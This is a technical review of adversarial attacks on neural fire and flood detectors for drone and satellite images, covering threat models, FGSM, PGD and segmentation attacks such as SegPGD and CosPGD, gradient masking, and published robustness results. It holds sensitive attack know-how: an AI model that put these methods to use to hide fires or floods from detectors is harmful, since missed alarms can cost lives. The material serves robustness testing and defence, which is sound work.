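# Adversarial attacks on deep-learning fire and flood detectors in satellite and drone imagery, and the defences tried against them

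## Fire and flood detectors, and what an attacker is assumed to control

Neural networks can detect wildfires and floods in drone and satellite images, and researchers, satellite companies and some fire agencies now use or are testing them. A neural network is a long calculation whose adjustable numbers, called weights, come from training on labelled examples. Someone who has the weights can compute a very small change to an image that makes the output wrong, so that a burning hillside is labelled as ordinary forest. This change is called an adversarial perturbation, and it is often too faint for a person to notice. Most research on the problem uses photographs of everyday objects, and only a few studies test fire or flood models directly.

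### One label or a map

An image classifier gives one label to a whole picture. For disasters the usual labels are fire, flood, earthquake (in practice, collapsed buildings) and normal. The last layer of the network produces a raw score z for each class, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Shianios, Kolios and Kyrkou (2024), in *DiRecNetV2*, write it this way:

softmax(z)ⱼ = exp(zⱼ) / Σₖ exp(zₖ)

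The sum runs over all the classes, so the probabilities add up to 1 and raising the probability of one class lowers the others. The class with the highest probability becomes the label. To change the label, an attacker only has to raise the score of one wrong class above that of the correct class.

A single label is inadequate for an image that shows two disasters. Shianios, Kolios and Kyrkou collected 300 such images, some showing both fire and flood, and replaced softmax with a formula that scores each class independently. Even without an attack, their network's weighted F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls with both misses and false alarms, was 0.964 on single-disaster images but 0.614 on the mixed ones.

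A segmentation network labels every pixel, producing a map of what is burning, burnt or under water. A 448 × 448 pixel input gets 200,704 labels instead of one. Object detectors, which draw boxes around flames or smoke, give an intermediate level of detail (Tzimas, Fotiou and colleagues, 2024, *Wildfire Image Analysis*). The map is worth the extra computation because it shows crews where the fire front or the flooded street is. A map also makes a successful attack harder to define, since it can be wrong along one road and right everywhere else.

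### Sensors, and where the model runs

Drones fly low and take sharp colour pictures, and some also carry a thermal camera. *FLAME 3* (Hopkins, O'Neill and colleagues, 2024) pairs colour and thermal images of a prescribed burn.

Optical satellites cover far more ground in far less detail. The European Sentinel-2 satellites record 13 bands of light, from visible colours into the short-wave infrared, where active fire stands out. Each pixel covers an area 10 to 60 metres across, depending on the band, according to the documentation of *SEN12-FLOOD*, a flood dataset. *Natural Disasters Detection in Social Media and Satellite imagery* (2019) notes that cloud, poor light and vegetation can hide the ground from these satellites, and that they pass over a given place only occasionally.

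Radar satellites such as Sentinel-1 send out microwaves and record the echo, so they work at night and through cloud. This makes them the natural choice for detecting floods, which tend to come with cloud. Smooth water looks dark because it reflects the signal away from the satellite. Flooded buildings and trees are harder to detect because the signal bounces off the water, then off a wall or trunk, and returns strongly. *Leveraging Citizen Science for Flood Extent Detection using Machine Learning Benchmark Dataset* (2023) describes the result as bright speckles in areas that should be dark. These speckles cause errors in flood maps even on images that no one has altered.

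Where the network runs depends largely on how long people can wait. Canadian fire managers want satellite data within half an hour and treat two hours as the cut-off, according to a survey cited in *Advancing Canadian wildfire technology through onboard processing and on the ground collaboration* (Heydrich, Macdonald and colleagues, 2026). NASA's global fire service, which processes satellite data on the ground, aims for three hours. FOREST-1, a satellite that the company OroraTech launched in 2022, detects fires on board and can send a notice within 3 to 10 minutes. Heydrich and colleagues have their own segmentation networks on a small satellite launched in June 2025.

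Drones process images on board for similar reasons, and *UAV-Assisted Real-Time Disaster Detection Using Optimized Transformer Model* also cites privacy and unreliable connections. DiRecNetV2 has only 0.8 million weights and processes 176 images a second on a Jetson Orin, a computer small enough for a drone to carry. Any defence for such a network has to share that modest hardware with it.

### The main datasets

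AIDERv2, from the University of Cyprus, is a set of aerial photographs in four classes: fire, flood, earthquake and normal. The dataset's own paper, Shianios, Kyrkou and Kolios's *A Benchmark and Investigation of Deep-Learning-Based Techniques for Detecting Natural Disasters* (2023), lists 5,070 floods, 4,384 fires, 2,405 earthquakes and 4,864 normal scenes, for a total of 16,723 images. The KIOS Research and Innovation Center of Excellence's *AIDERv2* record (2024) has the same table. Kose and Zhou's *Adversarial Training for Aerial Disaster Recognition* (2025) gives the size once as 167,723 images and once as "over sixteen thousand". The larger figure also appears in an online *AIDERV2* listing (2024), so it is probably a typing error that spread. The discrepancy does not affect Kose and Zhou's experiments, which used a balanced subset of 4,000 images, 400 of them for testing.

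The wildfire dataset Blaze has 5,408 aerial frames in five classes (burnt, half-burnt, non-burnt, fire and smoke), 404 of them with pixel maps of burnt ground, according to Aristotle University of Thessaloniki's *BLAZE* page. *FloodNet* (Rahnemoonfar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2020) provides drone images of the damage after Hurricane Harvey. It has 2,343 images of 3,000 × 4,000 pixels, with ten pixel labels that separate flooded roads and buildings from dry ones, according to *Leveraging Self-Supervised Features for Efficient Flooded Region Identification in UAV Aerial Images* (2025). *Sen1Floods11* (Bonafilia, Tellman and colleagues, 2020) has 4,831 Sentinel-1 radar tiles of 512 × 512 pixels from 11 floods on six continents.

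### Scores, and what each mistake costs

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model gets right. Kose and Zhou report 93.25% for their undefended classifier, or 373 of 400 images. Robust accuracy, which they call adversarial accuracy, is the same share after a stated attack has altered the images. The attack must be stated because the same network can have high robust accuracy against a weak attack and very low robust accuracy against a strong one.

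Accuracy works poorly for maps. Suppose that fire covers 1% of an image. A network that marks every pixel "no fire" is 99% accurate and useless. Researchers therefore prefer intersection over union (IoU), which compares the predicted area P with the true area T:

IoU = area of (P ∩ T) / area of (P ∪ T)

If a network marks 100 pixels as fire, 100 pixels are actually on fire, and the two sets share 50 pixels, the IoU is 50/150, or about 0.33. The blank map scores 0 for fire. But many papers report the mean IoU over all classes (mIoU). With two classes, the blank map's mIoU is (0.99 + 0)/2, just under 0.5, so a network can get a middling mIoU without finding any fire.

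Heydrich and colleagues' best network reached 95.1% accuracy but only 64.6% mIoU on Sentinel-2 fire images. Even the mIoU figure deserves some caution, because the "true" fire pixels are simply those above a brightness threshold in one infrared band, and that band is also one of the network's inputs. Flooded areas are usually larger, and the two measures are closer for them. *Concept-based explanations of Segmentation and Detection models in Natural Disaster Management* (Heydari, Said and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.91 pixel accuracy and 0.833 mIoU for a small network that maps floods from drone images.

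None of these scores separates a missed fire from a false alarm, and the two have very different consequences. Early detection keeps small fires from escaping control. If the detector misses one, the fire grows, and nothing prompts anyone to look again. A false alarm usually prompts a check by a person, a drone or a crew, which corrects the mistake. False alarms still do harm when crews are scarce, and after enough of them people stop responding. The difference can be just as large for floods. A map that shows a flooded road as dry can send an ambulance into the water, while one that shows a dry road as flooded causes a detour.

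Recall and precision separate missed fires from false alarms. Recall is the share of real fires that the model finds, and precision is the share of its fire labels that are correct. On clean images, Kose and Zhou's undefended classifier has a recall of 0.98 and a precision of 0.84 for fire. With 100 fire images in the test set, that means 2 missed fires and roughly 19 false alarms, which is a sensible balance for an alarm. An attack could reverse this balance with little effect on accuracy. Making the model label 50 fires as "normal" lowers accuracy as much as making it label 50 normal scenes as "fire", so robust accuracy alone cannot show whether an attack caused missed fires or false alarms.

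### What the attacker knows and may change

A robustness test has to fix the attacker's powers in advance. Security researchers call this the threat model.

Attacks differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about it, including its structure, weights and gradients (which show how the model's error would change if each pixel changed slightly). A black-box attacker has none of this and must work from a substitute model or from the target's outputs to repeated queries. Mei, Lian and colleagues (2023) add a gray-box case, in which the attacker has partial knowledge, in their remote sensing survey *A Comprehensive Study on the Robustness of Image Classification and Object Detection*.

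The perturbation budget, ε, limits how far the attacker may alter the image. If x is the original and x′ the altered version, then

|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

Authors usually give ε as a fraction of 255, the maximum brightness value in an ordinary digital image. With a budget of 8/255, a value of 100 can change to anything from 92 to 108. Kose and Zhou test 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255. They describe the changes at 4/255 as nearly invisible, and at 16/255 the altered picture still looks natural at a glance. This scale suits colour photographs. Radar and infrared readings have different units and ranges, so the same fraction need not mean the same physical change. Being "invisible to the eye" also means little for these images, because the eye can't detect radar or infrared.

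Attacks also differ in their aim. An untargeted attack succeeds if the detector gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack has to produce a particular one, such as "normal" for a picture of a fire. Untargeted attacks are easier, but a targeted attack is closer to what someone trying to hide a fire would need.

Finally, the attacks covered here happen at test time, when the model's weights are fixed and only the incoming image changes. In data poisoning, by contrast, the attacker corrupts the training images or their labels, so the model learns the wrong thing from the start. Controlling where training data comes from helps against poisoning, but it does not protect a clean, well-trained model from an altered image.

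### How realistic the threat is

Attacks that change pixels after the camera has recorded them may be hard to carry out in practice. The attacker needs access to the image stream between the sensor and the model, and a white-box attack also requires access to the model. Mei and colleagues write that white-box methods require so much information that using them in real situations is "quite challenging". The attacker cannot avoid these requirements by applying the same perturbation to the scene itself. The perturbation is faint and covers the whole image, and Mei and colleagues point out that cameras do not pick up such a pattern in the physical world.

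For systems that run on board, a further objection is that an intruder who can alter images inside the drone or satellite may also be able to delete the alarm, which is much simpler than computing a perturbation. The best reply is probably that a missing alarm or a dead video feed is easy to notice, whereas an altered image looks normal to the person who checks it. The strength of this reply depends on whether anyone compares the label with the image.

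Savva, Demirel and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Resilience, Efficiency, and Trustworthiness of Edge AI in Safety-Critical Systems*, treat manipulated sensor data as a serious risk for drones and other devices that run AI locally. They describe GuardAI, an EU-funded project, and base their case more on what an attack could do, such as making a drone misread its surroundings, than on recorded incidents. Kose and Zhou make a similar argument for disaster response, where a wrong label can delay help or send it to the wrong place.

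Keeping a model's weights private also gives only limited protection. Kose and Zhou start from ResNet-50, a standard network with publicly available weights, and train it further on a public dataset. Many image classifiers are built this way. A perturbation computed on one network often works on another, and the more closely an attacker's substitute resembles the real model, the less it helps to keep the real weights private.

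The stronger reason for white-box tests is that an attacker with full knowledge can do everything a less informed attacker can do within the same budget. A detector that withstands the white-box attacker will therefore withstand the others too, and testers don't have to guess what a real attacker might know. This worst-case figure is useful for a system that rescue decisions depend on, even if the worst case never happens.

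This guarantee covers only the stated budget and the stated kind of change. It is also only as good as the attack used to test the model, because a weak attack makes any model look robust. The figure does not predict how well a detector will perform in service. Kose and Zhou ran only white-box tests, and they name black-box and transfer attacks as the next step towards "more realistic adversarial threats".

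## How a white-box perturbation is computed

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a loss function L(x, y), which measures how far the network's output for an image x is from the true label y. The usual loss is cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. A white-box attack keeps the weights fixed and changes the image to increase the same loss.

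### One step: FGSM

Very close to a given image, the loss behaves almost like a linear function of the pixel values. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, adding a small perturbation δ gives

L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + Σᵢ gᵢδᵢ

The attacker needs the largest possible sum while keeping every |δᵢ| within the budget ε. Each term involves only one pixel value, so the attacker can choose them separately. Where gᵢ is positive, the best choice is to raise the value by the full ε, and where it is negative, to lower it by the full ε. Only the sign of gᵢ matters. This is the Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014):

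x′ = x + ε · sign(g)

A linear fire classifier shows how such small changes add up. It multiplies each pixel value, scaled from 0 to 1, by a weight, sums the results into a score s, and turns the score into a fire probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. Suppose the weights have a mean absolute size of 0.001, and the classifier gives an image a 90% probability of fire, which means a score of about 2.20. With ε = 4/255, or about 0.0157, FGSM can lower the score by

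0.0157 × 0.001 × 150,528 ≈ 2.36

The new score is about −0.16, and the fire probability drops to about 46%. The label changes to "no fire", although no pixel value has moved by more than 4 brightness levels out of 255. (In a real image the shift would be slightly smaller, because values that are already fully dark or fully bright can only move one way.)

Random noise of the same strength barely changes the score, because when each value moves up or down by 4/255 at random, the effects mostly cancel. If every weight has a magnitude of 0.001, the score typically shifts by about 0.006, nearly 400 times less than under FGSM. A detector that copes well with sensor noise can therefore still fail under attack.

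For a linear classifier, no perturbation within the budget does more damage than the one FGSM computes. Goodfellow and colleagues tried FGSM on a linear model that tells handwritten 3s from 7s. With a budget of 0.25, which is large but suits black-and-white digits, the error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are close enough to linear for the same mechanism to explain their weakness. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) provides evidence against this, reporting that a network's output bends more along the FGSM direction than along a random one. FGSM still fools many networks, but the gradient at the original image is a poor guide to the loss a full step away, and an attacker can usually do better by recomputing it along the way.

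### Many steps: PGD

Projected Gradient Descent (PGD) does this. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues made it the standard strong attack in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), and most later attacks build on it. It works as follows:

1. Add random noise between −ε and ε to every pixel value, to get a starting image x⁰.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
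3. Move every pixel value by a small step α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
4. Project the result back into the budget. With a budget of 8 levels, a value that began at 100 and has reached 110 goes back to 108. Values outside the valid brightness range also return to its edge.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there have been T repetitions.

In one line, with Π for the projection:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇L(xᵗ, y)))

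Sandoval-Segura explains in *Adversarially Robust Segmentation Models Learn Perceptually-Aligned Gradients* (2022) that the random start is the only difference from an earlier attack, iterative FGSM. For a targeted attack, the attacker replaces the true label with the desired one and steps in the opposite direction to lower the loss for that label.

PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst perturbation, because the loss has many separate peaks within the budget. Mądry and colleagues tested how much this matters by running PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each of several handwritten digits and small photographs. The peaks were far apart but very similar in height, so they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD. Their evidence comes from classifiers, and the conjecture has held up poorly for segmentation.

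The settings of a PGD test also need checking, because an attack that starts from the clean image can move a pixel value by at most α in each step, or α × T in total. If α × T is smaller than ε, the attack cannot use its whole budget. With α = 1/255 and T = 10, for example, it gives identical results at budgets of 10/255 and 16/255, which a reader could mistake for robustness. With a random start, a larger budget does change the starting noise, but the gradient still controls at most α × T of the movement.

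An attack with just enough steps to reach ε may still be too weak to test a model properly. *SegPGD* (Gu, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) uses a three-step PGD that can just reach ε, with α = 0.01 and ε = 0.03. A street-scene segmentation model trained against this attack had an mIoU of 28.79% after 10 PGD steps, 17.3% after 20 and 3.95% after 100, all with the same budget, so a 10-step test would have made it look moderately robust.

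### Attacking every pixel at once

To attack a segmentation model, the simplest approach is to average the loss over all N pixels and run PGD on the result:

L = (1/N) Σᵢ Lᵢ

Maximising the average cross-entropy across pixels works less well against segmentation models than the equivalent attack does against classifiers. The attacker wants the model to mislabel as many pixels as possible, but cross-entropy has no upper limit, so pixels that are already wrong can keep raising the average even if no more labels change.

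*Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models* (Croce, Singh and Hein, 2023) shows that the pixels the model already mislabels have the most influence on each step of the attack. If p is the probability of a pixel's correct class, the gradient of its loss with respect to that class's score has size 1 − p. A correctly labelled pixel with p = 0.9 therefore contributes a gradient of 0.1, while a mislabelled pixel with p = 0.01 contributes 0.99. On a wildfire map, the attack could keep increasing the loss on forest that the model already mislabels while a narrow fire front stays correctly labelled.

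SegPGD, the attack that Gu and colleagues propose, separates the two groups and gives them different weights:

L = ((1 − λ)/N) Σ Lⱼ + (λ/N) Σ Lₖ, with λ = (t − 1)/(2T)

The first sum covers the pixels that are still classified correctly, the second covers those already misclassified, and t is the current step number. In the first step λ is 0, so only correct pixels count. Halfway through, λ is about 1/4 and a correct pixel has three times the weight of a wrong one. By the last step the two weights are nearly equal. Keeping λ at 0 throughout works worse, because pixels that the attack ignores can return to the right label.

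Agnihotri, Jung and Keuper (2023), in *CosPGD*, object that this weighting is too abrupt. A pixel's weight jumps when its label flips, however close the decision was, and the direction of the attack can swing back and forth as a result. CosPGD instead weights each pixel by the similarity between the model's prediction and the true label:

L = Σᵢ cos(pᵢ, yᵢ) · Lᵢ, where cos(p, y) = (p · y)/(‖p‖ ‖y‖)

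pᵢ is the list of class probabilities for pixel i, and yᵢ is a list with 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. With two classes, the correctly classified pixel in the earlier example gets a weight of 0.99 and the misclassified one gets 0.01. Used as fixed multipliers, these weights reverse the imbalance and give the correctly classified pixel about ten times the influence of the misclassified one. The weights change smoothly as the prediction changes.

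The two research groups disagree about whether SegPGD or CosPGD is stronger. Agnihotri and colleagues attacked DeepLabV3, a common segmentation network, on everyday photographs with a budget of about 8/255. PGD lowered its mIoU to 6.79%, SegPGD to 2.69% and CosPGD to almost zero. Croce and colleagues ran SegPGD and CosPGD for 300 steps each on six other models, at three budgets per model, and SegPGD left the lower pixel accuracy in all 18 comparisons. The models and settings differ too much to tell which attack is stronger in general. A tester can't know in advance which will work best on a new model, so it makes sense to run both.

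### Why one attack is not enough

Croce and colleagues combine three attacks into one test, the Segmentation Ensemble Attack (SEA). The first uses a loss whose gradient fades to zero for pixels the model misclassifies with high confidence. The second leaves misclassified pixels out of the cross-entropy. The third does too, but also gives extra weight to classes with few pixels, which usually include fire. This weighting makes it better at lowering mIoU. Each attack starts with twice the allowed perturbation budget and then reduces it to the allowed level, which gets the attack past points where it would otherwise stall. SEA keeps the result that is worst for the model.

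Measured robustness can depend heavily on the attack used. At a perturbation limit of 12/255, one adversarially trained model had a pixel accuracy of 56.6% under CosPGD, 45.3% under SegPGD and 28.1% under SEA. Testing only with CosPGD would have overstated its robustness by at least a factor of two.

In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, a European Conference on Computer Vision (ECCV) paper, Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024) ran ten attacks, including a four-attack version of SEA, on 22 adversarially trained models. The images were everyday photographs and street scenes, and the perturbation budget was 8/255. Under attack, every model trained on half perturbed and half clean images classified at most 0.51% of pixels correctly.

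The table gives some of their results for DeepLabV3 on street scenes, as mIoU percentages calculated for each image and then averaged. DDC-AT is an earlier defence that trains on the half-and-half mixture. The last model was trained only on images perturbed with SegPGD.

| Attack | Ordinary model | DDC-AT | Trained only on perturbed images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.18 | 49.63 | 32.68 |
| DAG, step 0.001 | 5.48 | 45.29 | 32.80 |
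| DAG, step 0.003 | 1.04 | 20.80 | 32.80 |
| PDPGD | 1.48 | 11.22 | 31.87 |
| PAdam-CE | 1.39 | 1.09 | 23.11 |
| PAdam-Cos | 0.00 | 0.64 | 25.40 |
| Worst of all ten | 0.00 | 0.02 | 21.82 |

The ten attacks together reduce DDC-AT's score to zero. DAG, an older attack that considers only pixels the model still classifies correctly, barely lowers the score when its step is small, so that test alone would make DDC-AT look almost perfectly robust. With a larger step, DAG more than halves the score. The attacks rank differently on the last model, where PAdam-CE, a variant of PGD that adapts its step size, does the most damage of any single attack. That model keeps about two-thirds of its clean score, but its clean score is much lower than the ordinary model's.

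The most damaging attack also varies from image to image. In the cases that Halmosi and colleagues chart, no single attack was the most damaging for more than two-thirds of the images.

The choice of score also affects how robust a model appears. A robust model from Croce and colleagues kept 71.84% pixel accuracy under the ten attacks. Its mIoU was 32.79% when Halmosi and colleagues pooled the pixels of all the test images, the usual method, but 13.20% when they scored each image separately and averaged the results. The scores differ because the attacks left large objects mostly intact but erased small ones from the map. Nobody ran this comparison on fires, but a fire is small when early detection would help most, so pixel accuracy and pooled mIoU could hide the most serious failures.

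### Gradient masking and adaptive attacks

All of these attacks follow the gradient, so a defence can look strong because it makes the gradient useless to the attacker, even though harmful perturbations still exist within the budget. Researchers call this gradient masking. For example, a defence might round every pixel value to one of 16 levels before the image reaches the detector. A tiny change in a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD cannot use it to choose a direction. An attacker can still change the output by pushing pixel values across the rounding thresholds.

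Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe three ways in which defences cause this problem, and a way round each:

- Some defences include an operation with no useful gradient, such as rounding. Since the processed image looks much like the original, the attacker runs the defence normally but computes the gradient as if it had left the image unchanged.
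- Some change the image or the network at random, so the gradient differs each time. The attacker averages it over many random draws.
- Some pass the image through a long chain of calculations, which makes the gradient vanish or explode. The attacker rewrites the problem in terms of other variables that avoid the chain.

They then examined nine defences claiming white-box robustness from a leading 2018 machine learning conference. Seven relied on spoiled gradients, and the new attacks broke six of these completely and one partly. One of the other two was Mądry and colleagues' training with PGD, which kept 47% accuracy on small photographs at a budget of about 8/255. In *On Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models* (2023), Halmosi and Jelasity also attribute the apparent robustness of DDC-AT, a segmentation defence, to spoiled gradients.

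The listed methods are adaptive attacks, meaning that the attacker designs them using knowledge of both the model and the defence. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues consider them the most important part of any test of a defence (*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, 2019). Their reasoning comes from cryptography, where designers assume that an opponent knows how the system works and keep only a replaceable key secret. An attack that ignores the defence shows very little about the defence's strength, since a real attacker could learn how it works.

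Testing a defence with an adaptive attack does not guarantee a sound result. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen published defences whose designers had already tried adaptive attacks. No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen, and they conclude that a tester has to tailor the attack to each defence by hand. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) later found very little robustness in a newer method that had initially looked promising.

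This conflicts with the wish for a standard test that gives comparable figures. The usual standard for classifiers is AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020). It runs four attacks with fixed settings, one of which needs no gradients and so can expose gradient masking. SEA is a similar test for segmentation, but it has no gradient-free attack, and Croce and colleagues warn that it may overrate defences that mask gradients. It is probably best to run a fixed set of attacks as a minimum and add an adaptive attack whenever the defence does something unusual.

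Even a strong attack gives only an upper limit on robustness, because a stronger one may exist. A mathematical proof that no perturbation within the budget changes the output would rule that out. Carlini and colleagues prefer proofs where they are possible, but in 2019 the proofs covered far smaller perturbations than the best unproven defences seemed to withstand. They also applied only to the specific images checked.

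### Signs of a weak test

Athalye and colleagues and Carlini and colleagues list warning signs that a reader can often spot in a paper's tables:

- FGSM is the only attack. Its inventors never meant it as a strong test, and some models learn to resist it by masking their gradients.
- FGSM does more damage than PGD. PGD should be stronger, so it has probably got stuck.
- A black-box attack or random noise succeeds where the white-box attack fails, although the white-box attacker knows more.
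- A larger budget does not lower accuracy, or accuracy stays above zero when the budget has no limit. The first thing to check is whether α × T reaches ε. If it does, masking is a likely cause.
- Doubling the number of steps still lowers accuracy, which means that the attack had not finished.
- The testers used only the attack that the model had trained against.
- The testers computed the perturbation on the bare model and left out the defence.

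An evaluation can show none of these signs and still be wrong. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object that researchers have begun to treat five signs from Athalye and colleagues as a conclusive test for gradient masking. Focusing on defences that add random noise inside the network, they argue that the five signs do not cover every case. Carlini and colleagues say their own, longer list is also inconclusive, because some useless defences would probably pass every item and some of the best defences do not.

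## What attacks do to aerial disaster classifiers

Kose and Zhou's *Adversarial Training for Aerial Disaster Recognition* appears to report the only published white-box attack on a classifier trained to recognise fires and floods in aerial images. The attack cut the classifier's accuracy from 93.25% to between 21% and 31.25%, close to the 25% expected from random guessing among four equally common classes. The figures suggest that the attack was weaker than it could have been, and they do not show whether it hid fires or created false ones. A study of a satellite mining detector measured those two failures separately and found them very unequal.

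### The classifier before the attack

Kose and Zhou took 1,000 AIDERv2 images from each class, shrank them to 224 × 224 pixels, and used 800 per class for training, 100 for validation and 100 for testing. After 20 epochs of training, their ResNet-50 correctly labelled over 99% of the training images.

The classifier leans towards false alarms even when nobody attacks it. The precision and recall published for each class imply that, of its 27 mistakes on the test images, 19 were normal scenes labelled as disasters, 2 were disasters labelled "normal", and 6 were disasters mistaken for a different kind of disaster. Its most common wrong answer was "fire", and at least 13 of the images it mislabelled this way were normal scenes. Kose and Zhou attribute this to smoke and urban structures that resemble fire.

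### Forty-five versions of one attack

The attack was untargeted PGD, with three budgets, five step sizes (α) and three step counts. The table gives the percentage accuracy for all 45 combinations.

| Steps and budget | α = 0.001 | α = 0.004 | α = 0.008 | α = 0.010 | α = 0.020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps, ε = 4/255 | 31.00 | 29.00 | 29.50 | 30.00 | 31.25 |
| 10 steps, ε = 8/255 | 31.00 | 27.25 | 27.00 | 26.75 | 28.00 |
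| 10 steps, ε = 16/255 | 31.00 | 26.75 | 24.75 | 23.50 | 23.50 |
| 20 steps, ε = 4/255 | 29.50 | 28.00 | 28.75 | 29.25 | 30.50 |
| 20 steps, ε = 8/255 | 29.25 | 26.50 | 26.00 | 25.75 | 27.75 |
| 20 steps, ε = 16/255 | 29.25 | 25.25 | 22.50 | 21.75 | 23.25 |
| 30 steps, ε = 4/255 | 28.75 | 27.75 | 28.75 | 29.50 | 31.25 |
| 30 steps, ε = 8/255 | 27.50 | 25.75 | 25.25 | 25.75 | 27.50 |
| 30 steps, ε = 16/255 | 27.50 | 23.75 | 22.00 | 21.00 | 22.25 |

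With α = 0.001, ten steps can change a pixel value by at most 0.010, which is less than the smallest budget (4/255, or 0.0157), so all three budgets give 31.00%. Twenty or thirty steps are enough to reach the smallest budget but not the two larger ones, so only those two give identical results. These exact matches also suggest that the attack omitted PGD's usual random start. In all, 8 of the 45 combinations could not use their full budget.

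At α = 0.020, the step is too large for the smallest budget, 4/255 (about 0.0157), so the first step moves most pixel values to the edge of the budget. If the gradient then changes sign, the next step moves the value back past its original level. The attack therefore cannot make fine adjustments, which may be why the classifier kept 31.25% accuracy, the highest in the table.

The 31.00% accuracy at the smallest step size is probably the most worrying figure in the table. Changing pixel values by at most 0.010, or about 2.6 brightness levels out of 255, was enough to reduce accuracy from 93.25% to 31.00%. The strongest attack could change each pixel value six times as much, but it lowered accuracy by only 10 more points. Kose and Zhou write that accuracy drops sharply, "particularly when ϵ > 0.03", but most of the drop in their results occurs at or below a third of that value. They tested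 no weaker attacks, so the table does not show how small a change would still do serious damage.

### Why accuracy stops near chance

A white-box attack should push an undefended network's accuracy well below chance, often to zero, because the attacker knows the correct label and uses the gradient to move the image away from it. Here accuracy stayed above 25% in 35 of the 45 combinations. The lowest figure, 21%, has a 95% margin of error of about ±4 points because the test set has only 400 images. The AIDERv2 copy on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and models, has a test set of 1,654 images, which would roughly halve that margin.

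Attacks have reduced accuracy much further on classifiers of ordinary aerial scenes. Pikoulis, Mavrokefalidis and Lalos (2026) found in *Report on adversarial, context-aware and anomaly detection techniques* that PGD cut an undefended classifier's accuracy from 87.14% to 0.00%. Mei and colleagues ran AutoAttack on 23 networks trained on the same collection of scenes, the Aerial Image Dataset (AID), and all of them, including a ResNet-50, fell below 0.05% accuracy.

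This suggests, but does not prove, that Kose and Zhou's attack was weaker than it could have been. AID has 30 classes, including separate ones for dense, medium and sparse housing, so an attacker can often target a wrong class that looks similar to the right one. Fires, floods and collapsed buildings look less alike, so it may be harder to make a network mistake one for another. The reports of the AID results also omit details such as the budget, so those attacks may have been allowed to change the images more.

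If the attack did stall, one possible cause is the network's confidence. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss shrinks as the probability of the correct class approaches 1. A network that fits its training images almost perfectly can become so confident about some test images that the computer rounds this probability to exactly 1. The gradient is then zero, and PGD leaves the image unchanged, whatever the budget. That would fit the levelling off of accuracy in the table. Running AutoAttack on the same network would help check this, because some of its attacks do not rely on cross-entropy.

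Another possibility is that the attack succeeded against three classes and failed against the fourth. Each class makes up a quarter of the test set, so a network that labelled every image "fire" would score 25%, as would one that labelled every image "normal". The first would miss no fires but would set off an alarm for every normal scene, while the second would miss all 300 disasters.

Kose and Zhou aimed to analyse the attacked images class by class, but they published class figures only for clean images. At the strongest setting, the network mislabelled 316 of the 400 images, and they do not report how many of these were disasters labelled "normal". Their attack success rate of up to 79% does not show this either, because it is the share of all wrong labels under attack. It also counts images that the network already got wrong without the attack.

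### A mining detector that fails mostly one way

Grupioni, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks as a Diagnostic Tool for a Mining Detection Network*, counted the two kinds of error separately. They trained and tested a small network to detect mines in the Brazilian Amazon, where most mining is illegal, using colour images from the Sentinel-2 satellites. Of the 2,600 image patches in their dataset, half show preserved forest and half contain mines, which cover anything from a sliver of the patch to nearly all of it.

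On clean images the detector was 93% accurate, almost the same as Kose and Zhou's classifier. Its only errors were missed mines, 28 of the 200 in the test set, whereas Kose and Zhou's classifier mistook forest for mining. Most of the missed mines covered less than a fifth of their image patch.

The table shows the share of the detector's correct patch labels that then became wrong. The last three columns group the mines by how much of the patch they cover.

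| Change to the image | Forest labelled as mining | Mines missed, under 20% cover | Mines missed, 20–50% | Mines missed, over 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise, 4/255 | 45% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Low-pass noise, 4/255 | 0.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| FGSM, 4/255 | 100% | 4% | 4% | 6% |
| PGD, 20 steps, 1/255 | 94% | 70% | 58% | 36% |

One FGSM step at 4/255 made the detector label every forest patch as "mining" but hid only about 5% of the mines. The detector's accuracy after the attack must have been between 41% and 48%, which on its own could be mistaken for guessing between two classes, although the detector was calling almost everything a mine. Grupioni and colleagues conclude that the easy way to attack this detector is to flood its users with false alarms, which would exhaust the analysts who check them.

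PGD still hid 70% of the smallest mines with a quarter of the FGSM budget, and from 2/255 upwards the size of the mine no longer mattered. FGSM does badly here because it changes nearly every pixel value by the full budget at once, which covers the image in fine grain. The detector tends to classify grain as mining, so the grain makes mines harder to hide. The share of mines that FGSM hides even falls as the budget grows. A tester who ran only FGSM would have wrongly concluded that this detector rarely misses a mine under attack.

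### What the two kinds of noise show

Grupioni and colleagues traced the false alarms to fine texture by comparing two kinds of noise that don't use gradients. Random noise changes each pixel independently and looks like fine grain. Low-pass noise changes neighbouring pixels together and looks like soft blotches. Both had a budget of 4/255 and the same tiny effect on average brightness. With random noise, 45% of the forest patches (about 90) were misclassified as "mining", compared with 0.5% (1 patch) with low-pass noise.

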